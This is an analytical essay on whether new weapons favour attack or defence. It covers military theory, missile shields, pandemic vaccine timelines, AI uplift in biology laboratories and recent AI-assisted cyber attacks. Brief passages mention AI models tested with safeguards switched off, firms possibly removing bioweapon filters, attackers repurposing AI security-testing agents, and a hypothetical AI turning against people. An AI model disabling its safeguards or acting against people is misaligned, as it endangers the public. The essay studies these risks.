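Most of these weapons did not give attackers a lasting advantage. Angled fortresses, gas masks, convoys and cheap interceptors all took back much or most of what the new weapon had gained, and the machine gun helped defenders from the start. Only the ballistic missile has kept a clear lead for decades. The age of an answer doesn't explain very well how quickly it came into use, since the convoy was the oldest and still took two years. The quick answers used something people already had, and an army at war could order everyone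 to use it. Bastions were different because cities had to raise the money for them themselves. Reagan's missile shield could not be built at any price.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

Political scientists have mostly asked instead whether weapons that favour attack make war more likely. Robert Jervis's theory starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to protect itself may frighten its neighbours into arming too. Jervis argued that how bad this gets depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

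| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states may arm to attack, and nobody can tell who is peaceful | States can be fairly safe, but may still misread each other |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Attack is tempting, but preparations for it give a warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

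Jervis uses "advantage" in two senses. The first is the relative cost of offence and defence, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether, given existing forces, it is better to strike first or wait, which affects what happens in a crisis. Before 1914 leaders thought it was better to strike first, so each had a reason to hurry.

Offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart because defences can support an attack. A fortress can free an army to attack somewhere else. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles only worked against planes that came within range, but Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover. Jervis accepted this but still thought the distinction was useful, because some things strongly favour attack or defence. Russia's railways, for example, used a wider track than its neighbours', which slowed any army trying to cross the border by train.

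Glaser and Kaufmann meant their cost ratio to measure whether attack or defence has the advantage. They assumed that both sides use their forces about as well as possible, so the ratio does not change every time a general makes a mistake. The slaughter of August 1914 therefore reflects French tactics as well as the balance between attack and defence.

### How much depends on the weapon

Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* that those tactics matter most, because the way an army uses its equipment decides battles more than the equipment does. Since about 1918 the best armies have used what he calls the modern system. Their troops spread out and use cover and concealment, small units act on their own, infantry works closely with artillery, and commanders hold reserves further back. Each generation of weapons does more harm than the last to armies that don't do all this well, because they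 are much more exposed than armies that do.

*Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, notes that Biddle chose test cases that seemed to favour his opponents. One is Operation Michael, Germany's offensive of March 1918. The two sides had much the same weapons that had produced years of stalemate, yet the Germans broke through. Another is the Gulf War of 1991, where forecasters who counted Iraq's tanks and guns expected far heavier American losses than occurred. Even the closest estimate was more than twice the actual losses, and some official ones were more than 200 times higher.

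If Biddle is right, whether a weapon "favours offence" often depends on whose army is using it. That fits the convoys, which needed no invention, but it fits the V-2 less well, because no arrangement of troops in London could have stopped one.

The drones in Ukraine have reopened this argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the new technologies there amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how wars work. Layton Mandle, writing for the US Army War College, sees them as a further step in an older revolution in information. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, also called the change evolutionary, partly because both sides kept adapting, so drones gave neither a decisive edge. Two years and several drone generations later, the point about adaptation looks stronger than the description of the change as evolutionary.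 Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calls this mutual adaptation the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Keir Lieber doubts that technology has much effect even on whether wars start. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railways, the new artillery and small arms of the late nineteenth century, the tank and nuclear weapons. He found that technology occasionally favoured one side, but that leaders' beliefs about this had "little effect on the likelihood of war". Firepower ought to help defenders, and the mobility that railways and tanks provide ought to help attackers, but railways could rush defenders to a threatened border as easily as they carried invaders across it.

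Van Evera holds nearly the opposite view. He argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and that leaders often imagine it is easy when it isn't, as many did before 1914. The two disagree partly because they measure different things. Damon Coletta, in a review of Lieber's book *War and the Engineers*, notes that Lieber separates the equipment from the doctrine for using it, while Van Evera counts both. A belief in attack can come from generals' habits and careers rather than technology, and Lieber's test would miss that. Scholars haven't settled the matter. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, was still asking whether a meaningful balance exists, while noting that people debating policy on cyber weapons and East Asia take one for granted.

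Lieber's result, even if correct, is about why states go to war. It doesn't tell a merchant captain in 1916 whether to sail alone.

### Two balances that multiply

All of this treats one side as the attacker. When either state might attack, there are two balances, one for each possible attacker, and one can favour defence while the other favours offence. A 2026 essay in the newsletter The Course Correct works through an example using Glaser and Kaufmann's idea of a compound balance.

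A state on an open plain borders a state in the mountains. The plains state would have to spend 3 on attack for every 1 the mountain state spends on defence, so that balance is 3:1 and favours defence. But the plains are exposed, and the mountain state has built its army for attack. It needs to spend only 1 for every 6 the plains state spends on defence, a balance of 1:6. Each state can then compare what it would have to spend, on attack or on defence, to match 1 unit of the other's spending:

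| | To overcome 1 unit of the other's defence | To hold off 1 unit of the other's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plains state | 3 | 6 |
| Mountain state | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Defence costs the plains state twice as much as attack. The same is true of the mountain state, although it is better than its neighbour at both. So both may prefer to strike first. Multiplying the two balances gives the same answer in one step:

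3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

Both states lean the same way because attack is cheaper for each under the same condition. If the two balances are x and y, attack is cheaper for the plains state when x is less than 1/y, and for the mountain state when y is less than 1/x. Both conditions are equivalent to xy being less than 1. If the plains state fortifies its border until the second balance is 1:1, the product becomes 3:1 and both are better off defending.

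A low product doesn't make war inevitable, because it only compares two ways of spending money. It leaves out what each state wants, what a war would destroy and whether the two trust each other. The ratios also depend on the attacker's aim. In the essay's example, the balance is 3:1 for seizing half the mountain state's territory, but it might be 1:1 for seizing all of it, because a small population can't defend everywhere at once.

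### Why a shield can be destabilising

Fortifying the border helped in that example because walls make their owner harder to attack and do little else. Missile defence can also make it easier for its owner to attack others.

A shield against nuclear missiles can help a country that strikes first far more than one that is attacked. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either could destroy 900 of the other's before launch. Neither attacks, because the surviving 100 would be enough to ruin the attacker's cities. Then one builds a shield that can stop 100 warheads. If its rival strikes first with everything, 900 get through and the shield barely helps. If the shield's owner strikes first, its rival has only 100 warheads left to fire back, and the shield can stop them all.

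When a state builds a missile shield, its rival can't know whether it means to defend itself or to attack. The rival can build more missiles, hide them in submarines, or plan to launch at the first sign of an attack. Submarines are the safest option, because a surprise attack can't easily destroy them. Launching at the first warning is the most dangerous, because a faulty radar could then start a nuclear war. If the shield's owner knows its rival might do this, it also has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Between nuclear powers, protecting one's own people therefore counts as the offensive move, which Jervis called a reversal of common sense.

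The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each only two defended sites, and from 1974 only one. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on huge cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed over limits on testing for the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet leaders objected strongly to this planned missile shield, which was never built. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2025 President Donald Trump announced a new national shield, Golden Dome, at a projected cost of $175 billion.

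There is a reasonable case for small missile shields. One that can stop ten missiles might protect a country from an accidental launch or from a state with very few warheads, and would hardly affect a rival with thousands. But it is hard to convince the rival that the shield will stay small. Defences against conventional weapons mostly avoid this problem. Ukraine's interceptor drones don't reduce Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they can protect power stations without giving Moscow a new reason to fear a first strike.

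The Course Correct uses cases like this to argue against speeding up defensive technology without asking whom it will affect. In its last example, the plains state's new walls hold off the mountain state but also affect a third country, which has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon. That country had never used the weapon for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls make that spread less likely, so an attack becomes more attractive. The essay puts the compound balance between the plains state and the third country at 1:50, against the 3:1 the walls achieved with the mountain state. The geometric mean of the two is √(0.02 × 3), or roughly 1:4, so the region as a whole has moved towards offence. The averaging rule is arbitrary, as the essay more or less admits, and walls would have to stop nearly all travel to have this effect on a contagious disease.

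## Pathogens and the time needed to counter them

An attacker who wants to hit twice as many power stations has to launch about twice as many drones. But people who catch a contagious disease can pass it on, so the attacker pays only to start the outbreak, whether ten people fall ill or ten million. The defender's cost grows with the number of people at risk. If an attack costs $1 million and a vaccine costs $10 a person, vaccinating a million people would cost ten times as much as the attack, and vaccinating a billion would cost ten thousand times as much.

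Computer worms also copy themselves, but a defence against a worm is just as easy to copy. Microsoft could offer one patch to every Windows computer at almost no extra cost. With a vaccine, someone has to make each dose, keep it cold and give it to a person who agrees to have it.

Defenders don't have to vaccinate everyone, though. If each infected person would infect R others when nobody is immune, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. That is half the population when R is 2 and three-quarters when R is 4. A contagious weapon is also hard to aim and impossible to recall, so it may kill people on the attacker's own side.

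### Twenty doublings in 100 days

If an outbreak starts with C cases and doubles every d days, the number of cases after t days is

C × 2^(t ÷ d)

An outbreak that starts with one case and doubles every five days will reach 1,048,576 cases after 100 days (20 doublings) if nothing slows the spread. The spread eventually slows because people stay at home or recover with some immunity, but early on this calculation is a fair guide to the effect of delay. At that rate, a vaccine ready on day 105 instead of day 100 arrives when there are twice as many cases.

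| Cases double every | After 50 days | After 100 days | After 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1,024 | About 1 million | More than the world's population |
| 10 days | 32 | 1,024 | About 1 million |
| 20 days | 6 | 32 | 1,024 |

Only the ratio of t to d matters, so halving the speed at which the disease spreads helps exactly as much as halving the time it takes to get the vaccine. A delay of the same length is also worse in an epidemic than in software patching, because the harm multiplies while people wait.

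### From genome to vaccine

Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days later. Testing and manufacture took up nearly all the time after that. Britain authorised the first of the new mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome came out. By then, confirmed deaths worldwide had reached about 1.5 million.

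Delivery took even longer. At the end of 2021, more than a year after that first authorisation, about 58 per cent of the world's people had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries the share was below 10 per cent.

The G7 countries took up the 100 Days Mission in 2021. It aims to have safe, effective and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines approved and ready for scale-up within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*. The target covers only the time until large-scale production can begin, so most people would still be unvaccinated on day 100.

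In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding had fallen again, and the United States had closed programmes for new Covid vaccines and antiviral drugs. American cuts matter a great deal because the US government supplied 60 per cent of the money for this research between 2014 and 2023, according to *100 Days Mission* by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. CEPI adds that most of the roughly 25 families of virus known to affect people lack a full set of approved tests, treatments and vaccines. Ethiopia, Norway and Britain have since pledged $240 million towards CEPI's work from 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026).

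### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The mission was tested in May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus. Scientists had known about this virus since 2007, but there was no approved vaccine for it. By 29 November the country had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

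| | Covid-19 mRNA vaccines | Vaccines made for Bundibugyo |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Genome published, 11 January 2020 | Outbreak declared, 15 May 2026 |
| First volunteer vaccinated | Day 65 | 80 days after the first reported case |
| Efficacy trial begins | Day 198 | Day 199 |
| First authorisation | Day 326 | None by the end of November |

The two efforts took the same time, to within a day, to reach an efficacy trial. The starting points differ, since Covid had been spreading for weeks before anyone published its genome, but the comparison suggests that the world is about as fast as it was in 2020, with far less money behind the Bundibugyo vaccine. Lurie and Kelland (2026) reported in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that CEPI still needed $128 million in emergency funding in August to keep the work on schedule. They work for CEPI, so they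 have a reason to stress the shortage.

Preparation saved time in developing the Bundibugyo vaccine. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, getting from the first reported case to the first volunteer took more than twice as long, even though work on a vaccine had already begun. This time the University of Oxford adapted the technology of its Covid vaccine, and the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials (Lurie and Kelland). The institute has now made about 620,000 doses, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

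So a large stock exists before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. More money can't easily speed up the testing, because researchers have to wait to see who falls ill. The trial offers vaccination to the contacts of confirmed patients, so health workers have to find those contacts first. Lurie and Kelland describe contact tracing and other basic public health work in the area as far too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout.

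Some of the delay came from starting trials of vaccines that already existed. Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against the related Zaire virus, was available from the start, but the trial testing whether it also protects against Bundibugyo began only in October. On 4 November expert groups recommended adding two vaccines made for Bundibugyo, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026), and the first volunteer received the Oxford vaccine 26 days later. The longest delay was the 19 years between the discovery of the virus and this outbreak, when a vaccine for a rare disease in poor countries had few paying customers.

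The outbreak has grown steadily since the summer rather than doubling every few days. The country had confirmed more than 7,200 cases by 13 September, an average of about 60 a day since the declaration (CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). From then until the end of November, the average was about 67 a day. If cases had doubled every five days over those 11 weeks, 7,200 would have become about 300 million, more than twice the country's population. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, which gives health workers a chance to break chains of infection one at a time. Weak testing may also hide some of the growth.

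### Protection against pathogens nobody has identified

Masks, ventilation, air filters and germicidal light can work against many airborne diseases, including new ones. They wouldn't have done much against Ebola.

The evidence for masks is uneven. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial in 600 villages with more than 340,000 adults. Free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed Covid infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. If the reduction grew in proportion to mask-wearing, it would reach roughly a third with everyone masked, though that is a crude extrapolation. Abaluck's team estimated that a larger programme would cost about $1.50 a person. In a Norwegian trial published in 2024, 8.9 per cent of people asked to wear masks in public for two weeks reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2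 per cent of the control group. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected what they reported.

Ventilation looks more effective, but the evidence is weaker. In a study of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms, mechanical ventilation was associated with at least 74 per cent fewer Covid infections among pupils. Only about 3 per cent of the classrooms had it, and the schools that had it may have differed in other ways. Filters are cheaper, since anyone can tape a few to a household fan for under $100.

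Germicidal ultraviolet light has done much better in test chambers than in buildings. In one chamber, lamps that seem safe to use around people removed 98 per cent of airborne bacteria within five minutes. But a trial of ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found only about 12 per cent fewer respiratory infections over the whole study, and its main comparison was inconclusive. Residents can still infect each other in rooms without a lamp.

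A measure that cuts infections by 10 or 20 per cent sounds disappointing, but its effect compounds just as the disease does. Suppose each case infects two others five days later, and each of several independent measures prevents a fifth of infections. Starting from one case, the average outcome is:

| Measures in use | People each case infects | New cases on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | About 1 million |
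| One | 1.6 | About 12,000 |
| Two | 1.28 | About 140 |
| Three | 1.02 | 1 or 2 |
| Four | 0.82 | 0.02 |

Four modest measures together end this outbreak without a vaccine, and even one alone reduces it by a factor of almost 90. This result depends on the measures working independently, as with Lohn's layers of computer defence. But a filter adds less in a room with the windows open, and people who refuse one precaution often refuse others.

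Wastewater monitoring can reveal an outbreak earlier, so work on a vaccine can start sooner. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days earlier means a sixteenth as many cases when the vaccine is ready. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage before any doctor had seen a patient with paralysis. The health service offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine, and London recorded no paralytic case. The American national monitoring system cost about $125 million in 2025, or less than 40 cents per resident. However, most routine tests are designed to detect known pathogens. Finding an unknown one requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which is more expensive.

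### Why many researchers think attack has the advantage

Bengio and colleagues cite one study, from RAND, for the view that offence currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the five differences between attacker and defender that the RAND researchers found:

| Difference | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines | Attacker |
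| Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and defending against it costs billions | Attacker |
| An attacker needs one pathogen, but there are more than 1,500 known ones and many possible variants | Attacker |
| An attacker can fail and try again, but one failure of defence could be a catastrophe | Attacker |
| Governments and companies have more money, equipment and open access to science | Defender |

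A count of four to one doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The third difference matters much less for clean air than for vaccines, because a filter doesn't need a separate version for each pathogen. The fourth leaves out the chance that a terrorist who fails may be arrested and imprisoned. The billions spent on defence also protect people against natural epidemics, so counting all of that money as the cost of stopping an attack is misleading. The first difference is the hardest to answer, as Covid showed.

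Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also treats speed as central and expects defenders to have a better chance of keeping up in computer security than in biology. He supports work on vaccines, air purification and protective equipment, but thinks that for now protection will have to come mainly from safeguards against making biological weapons.

The program that blocks answers about biological weapons accounts for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some Anthropic models. Amodei worries that competitors could save that money by removing their own programs, while other people would bear the risk.

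He is also concerned about who could carry out an attack. People rarely have both the desire to kill strangers and the skill and discipline to make a biological weapon. If AI supplies the skill, the only remaining barrier is that few people want to kill strangers. Suppose, for illustration, that each person able to carry out such an attack has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 0.1 per cent. With a million, it is about 63 per cent.

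Amodei takes most seriously the objection that few people may have both the motive and the ability to carry out a biological attack. An attacker might catch the disease, can't easily choose the victims and would have to work patiently for months. Biological attacks have not been increasing so far, and Amodei would bet against one happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he considers this flimsy protection, because some terrorists do plan patiently, as the September 11 hijackers did.

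### Aum Shinrikyo

Biological weapons have proved hard to make and use, even for people with the motive, money and time. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had thousands of followers, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and its own laboratories and scientists. In the early 1990s it attempted several biological attacks in and around Tokyo, none of which caused any known deaths. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent, a chemical weapon, killed 14 people and injured hundreds (Amodei).

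Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members of Aum Shinrikyo and reported in 2011 that the sect had struggled because scientific knowledge could not replace practical experience. Their finding supports the view that instructions alone aren't enough, but it is also a reason to worry about AI, which might provide some of the coaching the sect lacked.

The case is less reassuring about the police, because nobody stopped Aum after its repeated failures. That left it free to try something else, much as RAND's fourth difference suggests. The agents Aum worked with also don't spread from person to person, so its failures show how hard it is to make even a non-contagious biological weapon, but not what would have happened after the release of a contagious one.

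### How much AI helps beginners in a laboratory

AI models do very well on written tests. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Researchers test separately whether this ability helps people with no laboratory experience, using harmless tasks that need similar skills.

The largest public trial of AI assistance for novices in biology found little effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with certain safeguards switched off, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per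 cent).

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed.

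Other results suggest a larger effect. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues' range includes a doubling but not a tripling, though the tasks were different. Bengio and colleagues describe one trial in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help, and earlier trials that found little or no effect. They caution that these trials were small and the participants may not have been typical.

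Trials of this kind also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it six months later, and AI companies have released much more capable models since.

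## Evidence that attack and defence stay in step

Biological attacks haven't become more common in recent decades, although biology has advanced enormously. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, cited this in 2023 as part of a broader argument. Tabarrok reasoned that if new technologies often let attackers overwhelm defenders, as people keep predicting, at least one past technological revolution should have caused a lasting jump in harm.

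### Three long records

The longest of Tabarrok's three records covers war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013. During that time armies acquired muskets, railways, machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons. The death rate mostly varied between about 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year, with almost no long-run trend. It was about as high in 1640, during the Thirty Years' War, as in 1940.

The second example is cybercrime. Although computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, criminals have never endangered a large share of online business. They still spread viruses and ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Tabarrok adds that American military spending on cyber security grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, about as fast as the part of the economy that depends on the internet.

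Finally, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs to explain why it would differ from all these earlier technologies.

The sequencing record is the weakest of the three. Sequencing reads DNA, but an attacker has to make and spread a pathogen. A fall in the price of sequencing from $100 million to $100,000 also makes little difference to a terrorist who can't afford either, and the price reached about $1,000 only in the mid-2010s. Biological attacks are also so rare that a change in their rate would be hard to see. If the world averages one attack a decade, the chance of a decade without any is 37 per cent, and if the average doubles, the chance is still 14 per cent.

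### Why the balance might correct itself

Tabarrok argues that attack and defence stay in step because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes invasion easier therefore also exposes the invader to attack, and both sides can use the same advances.

This works best for states, which have territory and cities to lose. A terrorist who is willing to die has much less to defend, and a criminal who locks a hospital's files has no hospital of their own to protect. Two sides with the same technology also can't always use it in the same way, as the NCSC argued about AI agents in September 2026. Critics also raised the case of an AI that turned against people. It couldn't catch a disease it released, but it would still be harmed if it depended on people to keep the power stations running.

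In 2024 Tabarrok's *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* added a second explanation, that more defences become worth buying as an attack threatens more damage. Defenders can switch to alternatives, as buyers do when a price rises. If oil doubles from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker that can use $150 of vegetable oil instead will pay only $150. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot an American president, so the Secret Service bought armoured cars and protective glass. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any defence that works and costs less than the carriers it would lose.

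Rising spending on defence can keep harm steady, which is a good reason to expect a new weapon to do less harm than first seems likely. But the cost of defence relative to attack may still have changed a lot. Suppose protecting a president used to cost $1 million a year and now costs $50 million, with the same risk of assassination. The assassination rate would stay flat even though protection costs 50 times as much.

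The argument also holds only if an affordable defence exists and the defender would bear the loss. Equifax had a cheap fix available, but most of the harm fell on other people. There is no affordable defence against a large nuclear missile attack, yet harm has been low despite the attacker's huge advantage, probably partly because fear of retaliation has helped to prevent such an attack.

Even when defenders adapt, they need time. Siena fell before its new fortifications were finished, so the strength of later fortresses did not help it. Several critics thought Tabarrok had asked the wrong question, because an attacker who wins during a brief advantage may keep the gains permanently.

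### What the averages leave out

Tabarrok's graph of war deaths uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 1 to 10 deaths per 100,000 people looks as large as a rise from 10 to 100. In today's population of about 8 billion, the first rise would mean 720,000 extra deaths a year and the second 7.2 million. War death rates can therefore keep returning to their old range even if some wars are catastrophic. One critic thought the graph showed the worst wars becoming deadlier since 1600. Another replied that war deaths vary too much for a few extreme cases to establish a trend. That seems right, but the same variation limits how reassuring the lack of a trend can be.

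Death rates are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders a strong advantage in the First World War, but millions still died. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a mathematical model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is best for both, because each can deter attack with few arms. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but wars tend to be smaller and quicker. The worst case is an intermediate offensive advantage, where states have to arm heavily to keep the peace and any war is long and destructive. If the model is right, a shift towards attack could reduce deaths.

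Control of territory might be a better measure, since the theory is about conquest. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land. A hundred thousand years ago the four largest human groups can't have held even 1 per cent, though better transport and administration may explain much of the increase.

In computing, the most obvious problem for the idea that attack and defence stay in step is encryption, which has greatly shifted the balance towards defence. In the Second World War, teams of skilled codebreakers read messages that Germany had encrypted with its Enigma machines. Today anyone can download a free program that protects messages so well that even a powerful government usually has to look for a way round it, such as breaking into the phone. In the 1970s mathematicians found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that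 others can hear, which many people had thought impossible, and online shopping and banking now depend on it.

Without that discovery, people would have put far less of value online. Viruses and ransomware might then have threatened the same small share of a much smaller internet, and the record would have looked just as stable. Harm can stay low because people avoid whatever they can't protect, and measures of harm don't include the businesses they never start as a result.

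Some of the gain from encryption may not last. In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, also warned that AI could threaten existing encryption standards. The two AI companies said there was no immediate danger and newer standards were unaffected. Defenders therefore have a replacement ready, and the danger depends on how quickly they install it.

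### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A long record of ordinary harm is weak evidence about an event so bad that it could happen only once. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

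Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
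2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems and protect global commons, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motivations.** People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

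Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's imaginary version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could try to ban the research or confiscate the glass, but the secret would get out and a few people would use it. Bostrom thinks it was luck that physics didn't work this way, since nobody knew beforehand how hard a bomb would be to make.

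The world would stay vulnerable until someone found an affordable way to stop the explosions or limit the damage, and such protection may be impossible. This is the most extreme form of the lag between a danger and its safeguard. An attacker in this example has nothing to gain or defend, so Tabarrok's first explanation doesn't apply. The second works only if there is a defence to buy.

Tabarrok's evidence can't rule this out. If one major invention in 1,000 were a black ball, people could make 200 and still have an 82 per cent chance of avoiding one. The record is also a weaker guide to the risk of extinction, because only people who have escaped extinction can look back at it. This matters less for Bostrom's threshold, the loss of 15 per cent of the population, which most people would survive. The lack of any such event since 1945 is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

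Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed, because people could change the three conditions. However, general protection against black balls would need much stronger global governance and constant surveillance of everyone, which could do great harm if a government abused it. Targeted measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories, would be far less burdensome but cover only some of the dangers.

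### Harm in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures for cyber attacks are less reassuring than the record Tabarrok used in 2023.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss in an incident | About $200,000 in 2008 | Almost $3 million in 2024 |
| Nationally significant UK incidents | 89 in the year to August 2024 | 204 in the year to August 2025 |
| Supply-chain events' share of large insurance claims, by value | 6% in 2024 | 15% in the first half of 2025 |
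| Japanese reports of unauthorised access to personal data | 303 in September 2026 | 830 from 1 to 16 October 2026 |

The loss figures come from the *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the research company Cyentia produced with CISA, the American cyber security agency. The study uses public records from 2008 to 2024, so it does not cover the AI attacks of autumn 2026. American prices rose by about 46 per cent over the period, so even if the figures are not adjusted for inflation, the median loss has grown roughly tenfold in real terms. Cyentia also found 7.5 times as many significant incidents as 15 years earlier.

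Multiplying those two increases would not give the growth in total losses, because a few huge incidents can dominate a total, and the largest intrusions now cost far less than they used to, although ransomware costs have soared. Firms also depend on computers much more than they did in 2008. The UK government estimates businesses' losses at £14.7 billion a year, about half a per cent of GDP. That fits Tabarrok's claim that cybercrime has never endangered a large share of the economy, but a steep 15-year rise is hard to describe as stability.

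Attackers have also gained more against some firms than others. The yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for small and medium-sized firms, but has eased for the very largest. This is what one would expect if good defences still work but many firms lack them.

The British figures come from Quinn's *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC*. The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled, yet the NCSC received about the same number of calls for support, according to Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks*. So the incidents became more serious, or the agency classified them differently. Attacks on Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover suggest that at least part of the increase was real.

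Insurance claims are useful evidence because somebody has checked the loss. The supply-chain figures, from Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), cover claims above €1 million for business interruption caused by problems at a supplier. They include technical faults as well as attacks, so a single faulty update could raise them.

For a while, official warnings in Britain went beyond the evidence. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise specifically in AI-assisted attacks.

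The attackers had mostly taken over programs designed for authorised security testing, which run AI agents against a network. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), these programs work faster and search more thoroughly than a person without them, but they don't give a typical attacker new capabilities or exploit new kinds of weakness. For now, they also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can easily detect them.

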